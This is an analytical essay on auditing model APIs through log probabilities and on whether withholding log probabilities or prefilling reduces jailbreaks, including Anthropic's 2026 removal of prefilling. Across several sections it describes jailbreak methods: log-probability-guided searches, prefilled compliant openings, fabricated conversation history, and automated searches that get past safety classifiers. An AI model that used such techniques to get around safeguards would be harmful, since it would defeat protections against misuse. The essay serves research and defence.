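Suppose an update moves the probability of one token from 0.50 to 0.52. An auditor who sees only text has to count how often the token appears. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of draws needed from each version is

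n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.52, this is 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 draws.

An API that returns log probabilities would show the token's log probability rising from −0.693 to −0.654. One query to each version would be enough if there were no noise, but in practice the number varies slightly between identical requests. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, the auditor needs four or five from each version. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the auditor needs about 100 from each.

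Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this principle. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. After repeating this, it computes

S = (1/m) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after the suspected change, and m is the number of different tokens seen. Shuffling the readings between the two periods shows how large S would be by chance.

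They compared the monitor with two text-based tests on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The alterations ranged from a single step of further training to removing all the weights. AUROC here measures how well each test separates altered models from the original.

| Test | Requests to each version | Yearly cost of sampling every prompt hourly, at GPT-4.1 prices | AUROC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected |
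|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | $0.14 | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 1,000 | $332 | 0.878 | 1/16 |
| Model equality testing | 250 | $146 | 0.670 | 1/2 |

The AUROC advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. At these prices, however, sampling 189 endpoints hourly for a year would cost about $63,000 with the algebra questions and $26 with log probabilities.

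Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

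The monitor detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this rules out only large changes. To avoid false alarms, it reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7. The shift from 0.50 to 0.52 has a log difference of only 0.04. The sensitivity in the table comes from laboratory comparisons that did not use this threshold.

### Noise, evasion and missing numbers

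The noise comes from ordinary operation. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers, with the model always choosing its most likely token, and no provider's outputs all matched those of a local copy. An auditor therefore has to compare averages, and can mistake the effect of different hardware for a change to the model.

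Cai and colleagues call log probabilities the strongest software check, but still not accurate enough. They measured how much log probabilities vary between software and hardware set-ups, but did not report a detection rate. Their method needs the original weights as a reference, so it doesn't work on closed models. Log-probability tracking doesn't need the weights because it compares an endpoint's current log probabilities with its earlier ones, but it cannot show whether the endpoint was serving the advertised model when tracking began.

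Both methods fail when the API returns no log probabilities, as with GPT-6 Astra. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints they could reach, or 23%, returned log probabilities. A provider can also make tracking more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

A dishonest provider could also recognise an audit and send only those requests to the genuine model. For example, it could easily spot a lone "x" arriving every hour. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing it would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes its audit harder to recognise by drawing fresh paraphrases of everyday questions each time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs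 with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) says that its method is untested against a provider who knows how it works.

Cai and colleagues suggest running models in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by about 3%. The certification would be much harder to cheat than any statistical test, but the provider has to install the system, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

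### Tests from 2026 that need only text

Researchers have since made small changes visible in text by using prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. If only two tokens are possible in the earlier example, the update from 0.50 to 0.52 opens a gap of ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08 between their logits. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax divides that gap by 0.01 to give 8, so the update moves the favoured token's probability from 0.50 to 0.9997. A few draws are then enough to detect the change, instead of 9,800.

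Chauvin and colleagues send random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on a larger version of the earlier benchmark. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, the new method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

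This test needs a temperature near 0 and a visible first token, but not log probabilities. The search for near-tied prompts succeeded on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. On models with fixed sampling settings, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, users can't set the low temperature that makes the test so sensitive.

For open-weight models, auditors can compute the missing log probabilities themselves. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, collect 200 replies from an endpoint and run the advertised model locally to see how surprising each reply is:

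z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

For each token t, sₜ is the negative log probability of the token the endpoint returned, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ under the advertised model. An honest provider may use different sampling settings, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the scores centre on 0. The test flags an endpoint if too many of its replies still score above 3.

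An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model equality testing, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, had no statistical power in the comparisons that were run.

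However, the test almost always missed one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when replies were long, and it missed heavily quantized endpoints when replies were short. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system instruction. Mei and colleagues work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, so independent replication would be useful.

Auditors need another approach for closed models sold by resellers, because they can't run the weights themselves. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompt an endpoint for random digits or coin flips and compare the answers with those from the official API. Models deviate from randomness in characteristic ways, so the answers serve as a fingerprint. Among pairs of models with sufficiently different fingerprints, the test detected a substitute answering 30% of requests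 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. The test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, which the researchers attribute to real differences in quantization and low-level software. A customer who only wants to verify the model's identity would count many of those results as false alarms.

Cruder tests are enough to catch the worst resellers. Zhang and colleagues cite *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which found that about 46% of the unofficial endpoints it checked failed identity verification. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. *Real Money, Fake Models* also used model equality testing on three resellers, and warns that passing the test does not certify that a provider serves the right model.

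Text-only tests are therefore adequate for detecting that a model has been replaced with a different one, and for many audits of open-weight models. They are least adequate for detecting small changes that a developer makes to its own closed model, because the auditor has no weights and no second source to compare with. If the developer also fixes the temperature and returns no log probabilities, the auditor can only use ordinary sampling. At 250 requests per version, this can reveal a different model but will often miss a small amount of further training. It is more expensive with reasoning models, because the auditor also pays for the reasoning behind every sample.

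## How much protection comes from withholding log probabilities

Log probabilities help attackers for the same reason that they help auditors. The safety argument for withholding them has three steps (stopping others from copying a model's parameters is a separate reason):

1. Log probabilities tell an attacker whether a failed attempt came close.
2. That feedback makes it cheaper to search for a jailbreak automatically.
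3. Withholding log probabilities therefore reduces the number of successful jailbreaks.

The evidence mostly supports the first two steps. The third doesn't follow from them alone, because it also depends on what attackers do instead.

### What an attacker can learn from a refusal

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries, and a change of wording raises this to twice in 10,000. An attacker who sees only text gets a refusal almost every time with either wording. Telling the two wordings apart would take about 235,000 replies to each, by the same formula that gave the auditor 9,800 draws. A log probability that tracked compliance would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, and a few requests would reveal the difference.

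Log probabilities are an imperfect guide for attackers. For *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request 1,000 times and got varying log probabilities. They say this noise made their search less effective, though it still largely succeeded. Log probabilities also describe only the model, so an attacker can't learn from them whether a separate safety classifier would block the reply.

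### Does the feedback make attacks more successful?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests on three OpenAI models and counted a success only when GPT-4, as judge, gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score.

| Model | Success without log probabilities | Success with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed | 0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% | 68 points |
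| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 28 points |

The differences probably overstate what log probabilities contributed, because the attack that used them also made many more attempts than the text-only attack. Other researchers had already reached 59% on GPT-4 Turbo with a text-only attack, though on a different set of requests. Measured against that result, the gain is 37 points instead of 68.

Log probabilities seem to matter more for attacks that use altered images. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports that using log probabilities made these attacks substantially more successful on every model tested, and that one kind of attack worked on the Qwen and Llama models only when it used them.

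There is little newer evidence. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) reports 75.2% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo for an attack that uses log probabilities, compared with 52.8% for an older attack. Because these are two different attacks, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of log probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also already jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo without needing log probabilities.

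An attacker without log probabilities can still get some feedback. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's origin, approximates log probabilities by repeated sampling. Its method needs only a rough ranking, which takes up to 16 samples for each prediction.

An attacker can get past a safety classifier without log probabilities, by learning only whether each request was blocked. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) did this to Anthropic's classifiers with an automated search. The search cost only $330, but it took about 660,000 requests, which is the greater obstacle. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect that an ordinary account would have been banned for triggering the classifier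 so often.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a feature is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. For jailbreaks, a simple measure is

marginal risk = success rate with the feature − success rate without it

where each rate belongs to the best attack available in that situation. An attacker who loses access to log probabilities can switch to the next best method. If an attack that uses them succeeds 96% of the time and the best text-only attack succeeds 59% of the time, withholding them prevents 37 points of success, not 96. If a text-only attack already reaches 100%, withholding them prevents nothing.

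OpenAI's change to logit bias is a small example of switching. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, two earlier attacks relied on logit bias affecting the log probabilities that the API returned. Both stopped working after OpenAI removed that effect, but the new attack in the table above didn't need it.

Attackers can also develop an attack on a model that provides log probabilities and use it on one that doesn't. Anthropic offered no log probabilities for any of the six Claude models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, but attacks developed on OpenAI's models succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on four of the six. Withholding log probabilities gave those four models little protection while another company still provided them, and attackers can always get them from open-weight models.

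The same attacks failed completely on the other two models, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers succeeded on these only by prefilling, and GPT-4 wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as harmful. Withholding log probabilities may therefore have protected both models from a direct search, but this helped little while prefilling remained available.

### Returning only five values

A company could compromise by returning fewer log probabilities instead of none. Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, tested how much this weakens an attack on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. They scored replies from 0 to 5 for how much usable harmful information they contained:

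| What the attacker could use | Average score, first set of requests | Average score, second set |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Best text-only attack tested | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Top 5 log probabilities | 2.21 | 1.67 |
| Top 10 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Top 50 | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Full vocabulary, about 128,000 | 3.05 | 2.83 |

Cutting the list of log probabilities from the full vocabulary to five values removed only about a third of the attack's gain over no attack on the first set, and a little under half on the second. The attack did slightly worse with ten values than with five on both sets, so small differences between these scores are probably noise.

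An API that already limits customers to 20 values would therefore gain little protection from a limit of five, and the lower limit would hide more of the rare answers that researchers want to measure. A stricter compromise is to return only the log probability of the sampled token. Researchers could still test the calibration of the model's own answers, but an attacker could still see how much probability the model gave to a refusal. Wang, Hu and Wagner didn't test this compromise.

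The scores rate the content of each reply and are not success rates. A 2 means the reply was relevant but general, and a 3 means it answered directly but was too simple or incomplete to be likely to cause severe harm. An average of 2.21 shows that the attack often overcame the model's refusals, but not that a typical reply was dangerous.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable closed model, the attack averaged 3.19, compared with 1.38 for the best text-only rival. The gap was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 1.74 against 1.33. Wang, Hu and Wagner think a model's greater knowledge makes the attack more effective. If so, exposing log probabilities could be riskier on stronger models, though two models are not enough to establish this.

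However, the attack also requires prefilling, where the API continues a reply the attacker has begun. Gemini 4 doesn't allow this, so the attack as described wouldn't work there even if Google still returns log probabilities. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later jailbreak that needs prefilling but not log probabilities. Removing prefilling would be more effective against these two attacks than withholding log probabilities.

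### What attackers achieve with text alone

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to attack four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence against jailbreaks. The red teamers worked through a chat interface, without log probabilities or prefilling, and could take as many turns as they liked. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had up to 30 minutes per request.

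The red teamers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of the requests, depending on the defence. Six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3% to 68.3% against the three defences that the researchers tested with both methods. Two of those automated attacks used the model's weights, which reveal far more than log probabilities do. The comparison is uneven, because the automated attacks had only one turn and human time costs far more. But it shows that people with a chat window could beat defences that held up well against attackers with much better technical access.

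These were small models from 2024. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two much newer ones, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Claude Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Another language model ran the attacks and saw only the text of the replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

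| Type of text-only attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated revision of one request | 7.66% | 4.70% (incomplete) | Not run |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The best text-only method therefore worked on about one request in 12 for Opus 4.8 and one in 20 for Fable 5. Fable 5 did better partly because it returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts in the two attack types that Franco ran in full on all three models. When the search over rewordings got a reply, it succeeded about 10% of the time on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

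Real attacks could succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. The judges saw only replies that a first automated check had flagged, so they couldn't catch any successes it missed. On the other hand, the study left out the extra filters and monitoring that companies use in their products. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of Fable 5.1's worse results.

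Since Anthropic's API returns no log probabilities, the study can't measure how much risk they would add for these models, but it does show the most they could add. If text-only attacks succeed on 5% of requests, log probabilities could add anywhere from 0 to 95 percentage points. This upper limit varies by subject. On Fable 5.1, the two text-only methods tested succeeded in 45.6% of attempts to get help with psychological manipulation, but in none of the attempts to get help exploiting software flaws.

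### When withholding them still helps

Withholding log probabilities can offer some protection even if an attacker has another method that would eventually work, because that method may cost more. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10 to find with log probabilities and $1,000 without them. Withholding them stops an attacker with $100 but not one prepared to spend $1,000. A useful estimate of marginal risk therefore has to compare attackers with and without log probabilities on the same budget.

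Li and colleagues found that a successful jailbreak took human red teamers 13 to 17 minutes on average. At that rate, getting 1,000 harmful replies, each from a separate conversation, would take more than 200 hours of skilled work, not counting failures. That could deter a fraud operation that needs harmful text in bulk. It would matter much less to someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question, and Li and colleagues note that malicious users generally want only a few answers.

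*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, a 2025 survey, says that attacks based on log probabilities may become less effective when an API withholds them. Withholding them protects more if attackers have no equally good alternative, and the easy alternatives may also stop working. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says that some safeguards are improving quite a lot, although all remain vulnerable, and expects attacks to become more complex. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked nearly all attempts with most of the jailbreaks it tested, and that some of the others made the model much less capable. The exception was the method of Davies and colleagues, which got past the classifiers at least 92% of the time with little loss of capability.

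Log probabilities therefore probably added almost no risk for a model as easy to jailbreak as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they could add considerable risk for a current model that resists most text-only attacks. Anthropic could measure the added risk on its own models by running the same attacks with and without log probabilities, at equal cost. Outsiders could try this on the GPT-6 models that still return log probabilities, but only with reasoning off, so the result might not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

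## The dispute over prefilling on the Claude API and its removal

In February 2026, Anthropic released its first Claude model without prefilling. About a year earlier, an OpenAI employee had publicly urged Anthropic to disable the feature, and someone speaking for the company had explained why it hadn't.

In early 2025, evhub asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, what Anthropic should do differently. The question appeared in *evhub's Shortform* and was asked on behalf of an Anthropic team whose duties include finding the company's mistakes. Ted Sanders, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, suggested disabling prefilling. He wrote that it was a known way to jailbreak models and that, as far as he knew, no model, including Claude, resisted it perfectly. He said OpenAI had disabled it for safety, despite knowing that customers loved the extra control.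 OpenAI's current documentation leaves open whether prefilling is allowed, but his comment establishes that it was disabled in early 2025.

Sanders also argued that a company that drops a popular feature alone may lose customers to rivals that keep it, but loses much less if the rivals drop it too. He thought all the major providers could plausibly end up disabling prefilling, but that the longer some kept offering it, the likelier it was that everyone would give up and serve models in less safe configurations.

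Developers of open-weight models can't join such an arrangement, because anyone who runs the weights can write the start of the reply. The arrangement could still be worthwhile if closed models are more capable and therefore more useful to an attacker.

The participants at first meant different things by prefilling. One took it to mean adding complete, invented replies to the conversation history. Sanders answered that OpenAI allowed that too, and that he mostly meant partly written replies. The difference affects how much his proposal would have prevented.

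He said he was open to the counterargument that prefilling adds little harm beyond what other jailbreaks make possible. This marginal risk depends partly on how models learn to refuse.

### Why the first words of a reply matter

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A refusal normally begins with words such as "I can't help with that", and the text that naturally follows is harmless. Training can therefore make a model look safe by making that opening very likely, while hardly changing what the model would write after "Sure, here are the steps".

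If replies that open with a refusal never turn harmful, the probability of a harmful reply is

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening)

Prefilling a compliant opening sets the first factor to 1. These invented figures show what follows:

| Model | Compliant opening | Harmful continuation after it | Harmful replies without prefilling | Harmful replies with prefilling |
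|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 90% |
| After training that affects only the opening | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |
| After training that also affects the continuation | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |

In ordinary use, the second model looks about 95 times safer than the first, but prefilling removes the whole improvement. The third model has also learned to stop and refuse after a compliant start, so prefilling affects it much less.

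Open-weight models seem to be closer to the second row than the third. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a 2026 paper by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested more than 20 prefilling strategies on several model families. The attacks consistently worked against all the major current open-weight models. Some large reasoning models partly resisted generic openings, perhaps because their reasoning let them reconsider, but openings tailored to the model still worked.

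Struppek and colleagues point out that closed models typically have external defences as well, so their results don't apply directly to commercial APIs. The evidence for those APIs is thinner. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed prefilling to jailbreak Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, but Wang, Hu and Wagner's attack on Gemini 2.5 also used log probabilities, so it doesn't show what prefilling contributed by itself.

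In evhub's thread, Abhinav Pola described a small experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He used WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and put 100 invented exchanges before the real question. The model refused 1.5% of the time when he entered these exchanges through the API's user and assistant roles, but every time when he pasted them in as plain text labelled "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:".

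Pola took this as support for removing prefilling, but he tested fabricated history. OpenAI allowed fabricated history while it blocked prefilling, according to Sanders, and a ban on partly written replies would not have stopped the technique. The experiment also covered only one model, and Pola didn't report how often that model declined without any invented exchanges. The results do suggest that text in the assistant role influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more than the same text pasted into a message, which would presumably make prefilling effective as well.

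### Whether the protection was worth the cost

Several readers voted against Sanders's suggestion, and he asked why. One critic replied that disabling prefilling was not on the "cost-robustness pareto frontier". This means that some other measure would give the same protection with fewer drawbacks, or more protection with the same drawbacks, but the critic didn't name one.

The critic also thought that AI companies should generally not prioritize jailbreak resistance over other concerns, except as practice for defending later, more dangerous models. Removing a setting from an API would be poor practice for that, because it teaches a company little about defending a model. Sanders's proposal can be partly defended against this objection, because a measure can be worthwhile for the harm it prevents now, even if nobody learns from it, and a company can remove a setting without diverting many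 researchers from other work.

More radically, the critic tentatively favoured offering the public "helpful-only" models, which aren't trained to refuse requests, alongside the normal ones. Blocking prefilling would then be almost pointless, since an attacker could choose the model that doesn't refuse. The critic's main worry was that this would set a precedent, and companies might go on releasing helpful-only versions of much more powerful models after it had become reckless to do so.

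The critic also conceded that a responsible company, meaning one that could afford to insure against the harm it caused, would probably need protection against jailbreaks once models were somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons. Even at the time, the critic thought that resisting jailbreaks while giving researchers helpful-only models would probably be better than making no effort, judged by ordinary costs and benefits, which is close to a case for vetted access.

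But the critic doubted that companies would hold to such a standard when it mattered most. To meet it, they would have to keep the total risk of an existential catastrophe below roughly 0.25%, which would probably require shutting down, and they did not plan to do that. The critic was therefore less interested in pressing them over smaller harms, such as $30 billion a year, especially if this diverted effort from reducing the larger risk. On this view, removing prefilling would reduce direct harm now but increase risk in the long run.

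That last claim is the weakest part of the argument, because the critic gives no mechanism for it. The most likely mechanism is lost safety research, since Wang, Mahajan and colleagues note in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that evaluations often rely on prefilling. In that case, a company could remove the feature for the public and keep it for researchers. Helpful-only models wouldn't fully replace prefilling, because they can show what a model is able to do but not how the version customers use would continue from a given opening.

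### Anthropic's answer: classifiers outside the model

A commenter in evhub's thread, using "we" for Anthropic, gave "one reason" for allowing prefilling: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill." Anthropic had announced these safety classifiers, which check both requests and the model's replies, on 3 February 2025.

Constitutional classifiers are named for the way Anthropic trains them. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial training examples, and can change the rules and retrain when a new threat appears. Willison notes in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the output classifier checks a reply while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway. This matters for prefilling because an attacker who has pushed Claude past the point where it would have refused still has to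 get the harmful text past a second model, whose decision doesn't depend on how the reply began.

Suppose prefilling raises the share of harmful requests that Claude complies with from 20% to 80%, and the classifier misses 1% of harmful replies. If its misses are independent of prefilling, meaning that it is no worse at catching replies obtained this way, harmful output rises from

0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2% to 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8%

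With the classifier, prefilling adds 0.6 percentage points to the attack's success rate, compared with the 60 it would have added without the classifier. Prefilling still quadruples the success rate, so an attacker needs about 125 attempts for each success instead of 500.

The value of those saved attempts depends on how the company bans accounts. If only blocked replies count towards a ban, prefilling gains the attacker nothing in this example. The classifier blocks 19.8% of attempts and misses 0.2% without prefilling, and blocks 79.2% and misses 0.8% with it. Either way, the attacker triggers the classifier 99 times for each success, so an account that lasts for 50 blocked replies yields about half a harmful reply on average. If requests that Claude itself refuses also count, prefilling lets each account produce about four times as many harmful replies.

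However, the classifier's misses may not be independent of the model's failures to refuse. An attacker can prefill the start of a reply in code or an unusual format, which might make the model more likely to comply and the classifier less likely to recognise the result. The prefilled text might also contain the incriminating part of the answer, so the model's addition looks innocent unless the classifier reads both parts together. Dependence can also help the defender, because an opening that promises weapon instructions makes the attacker's purpose obvious.

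| Invented case | Claude complies | Classifier misses | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefilling | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Prefilling, independent misses | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Prefilling that disguises the reply | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Prefilling that gives the attacker away | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

In this example, prefilling increases harm only if the classifier misses more than 0.25% of prefilled replies. Anthropic could therefore test whether the classifier is "robust to prefill" by measuring its miss rate on harmful replies with and without a prefilled opening. The reply in the thread included no figures.

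The published tests are broader. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, who developed the system, reports that red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that extracts answers to most of the test questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This definition of failure is demanding because a method that worked on only one or two questions wouldn't count, even though an attacker may want only one answer.

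The result also comes from a prototype that would have been hard to sell. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation. A revised version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It did about as well as the prototype, but in automated tests rather than against thousands of hours of human jailbreak attempts.

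These drawbacks are relevant to the critic's point about cheaper measures. Disabling prefilling needs no extra computation and blocks no ordinary requests, but every developer loses a useful feature. Classifiers let developers keep the feature, but they require ongoing computation and can block ordinary requests. If a company already runs classifiers, disabling prefilling as well may add little protection, so Anthropic's reply is reasonable within its limits.

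Anthropic had invited the public to attack a demonstration of the classifiers, but Pola was not convinced that this had drawn a representative sample of real jailbreaks. The demonstration seemed to allow only one prefilled turn, whereas real attackers would typically fabricate hundreds. He was fairly convinced that defences against fabricated turns would improve. A long invented history shouldn't affect a classifier much if the final reply is still recognisably harmful, but it could if the history taught the model a code.

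Later results mostly support Anthropic's position. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that an attacker in its bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak against the original system. For a newer system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes more than 1,700 hours of red teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. But Davies and colleagues got past Anthropic's classifiers with their automated search. None of these results isolates the effect of prefilling.

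The classifiers also cover a limited range of subjects. Anthropic built them chiefly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists three categories of blocked request: cyber attacks, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If an attacker prefills a reply about fraud or psychological manipulation, much of the protection probably has to come from Claude's own training, which would offer little if it is shallow. The answer given in the thread was therefore stronger for the most catastrophic misuse than for ordinary crime.

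### The removal with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The release notes say that the model "does not support prefilling assistant messages" but give no reason. The entry for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, four months later, gives no reason either.

Software developer ProAndMax writes in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that developers had little warning and there was no deprecation period. Requests that ended with an assistant message began to fail with a 400 error. ProAndMax reports that Anthropic's migration guide offered two replacements, structured outputs or rewritten prompts.

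Developers commonly used prefilling to begin Claude's reply with an opening brace and a field name, so that it would return data a program could read instead of a chatty sentence. Structured outputs do this better because they make the whole reply, not just its start, follow a format the developer specifies. They had left beta on 29 January, a week before the removal, so Anthropic already had a finished replacement for this use.

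Developers can instead rewrite the prompt to ask Claude to begin in a certain way. ProAndMax published a small program that automates this by intercepting the prefilled text and turning it into a system instruction to start the reply with those words. Developers can keep their existing code, but the model may ignore or refuse the instruction, whereas a prefilled opening was fixed. This is a minor nuisance for developers who want neatly formatted data, but a real loss for anyone who wants Claude to continue a half-finished answer exactly from where it stops.

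Structured outputs could bring back part of the risk. If a developer can require the first field to contain a fixed sentence, the reply would open with words the developer wrote. Anthropic would need to restrict such formats, or rely on its classifiers, to get the full safety benefit of removing prefilling.

Safety is one plausible motive for the removal. Anthropic may have come to agree with Sanders, or wanted protection for subjects that its classifiers don't cover. Neither would contradict the earlier reply, which gave only one reason for keeping the feature. Anthropic's researchers had reported good results for the new classifiers only the month before, which makes it less likely that the company removed prefilling because it had lost confidence in classifiers as a defence.

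A technical motive is also plausible. Opus 4.6 introduced a recommended mode called adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before it replies. Prefilling fits badly with this because the customer fixes the opening of the reply before the model has thought about the question. The entry for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists in a single item that adaptive thinking is always on and that prefilling isn't supported. But this can't be the whole explanation if Opus 4.6 can also answer without reasoning, as the word "recommended" implies. Anthropic could have kept prefilling only for requests with reasoning off, just as OpenAI does with log probabilities on some models.

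Whatever the motive, the removal blocks only partly written replies. Customers can still fabricate conversation history, so the technique behind Pola's 1.5% figure remains available in principle. It is unclear how well it works on current models, because his experiment used a model that is now several generations old.

### Which Claude models still accept a prefilled reply

Anthropic's release notes from February to early September 2026 give only a partial answer:

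| Claude models | Position on the Claude API by 3 September 2026 | Prefilling, according to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5 | Retired 19 February | Not mentioned |
| Haiku 3 | Retired 20 April | Not mentioned |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Retired 15 June | Not mentioned |
| Opus 4.1 | Retired 5 August | Not mentioned |
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | No retirement recorded | Not mentioned |
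| Opus 4.6 | No retirement recorded | Not supported |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | No retirement recorded | Not mentioned |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | No retirement recorded | 400 error |

The three models numbered 4.5 are the most likely to accept a prefilled reply, because they predate the removal and the notes record no later restriction on them. Whether Sonnet 4.6 accepts one is less clear. The model came out 12 days after Opus 4.6, and ProAndMax refers to "Claude 4.6" as a whole. Its successor, Sonnet 5, probably behaves the same way, because prefilling is not among the three behaviour changes Anthropic lists for developers upgrading from Sonnet 4.6. Each model could be tested with a single request ending with an assistant message, which would produce either a continuation or an error.

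Anthropic retired six older models from its API in the six months after it launched Opus 4.6, though approved researchers can ask for continued access. When it retired Haiku 3.5, it said the model was still available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Prefilling is therefore available mainly on ageing Claude models, and a researcher who uses one learns about that model rather than its replacements.

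## Prefilling as a method of safety evaluation

Prefilling lets an evaluator start a test at a point the model would rarely reach by itself. The evaluator can write the opening of a harmful answer and see whether the model stops, or put the model in the middle of misconduct and see whether it continues. The evaluator can also write the first words of a confession and let the model finish it.

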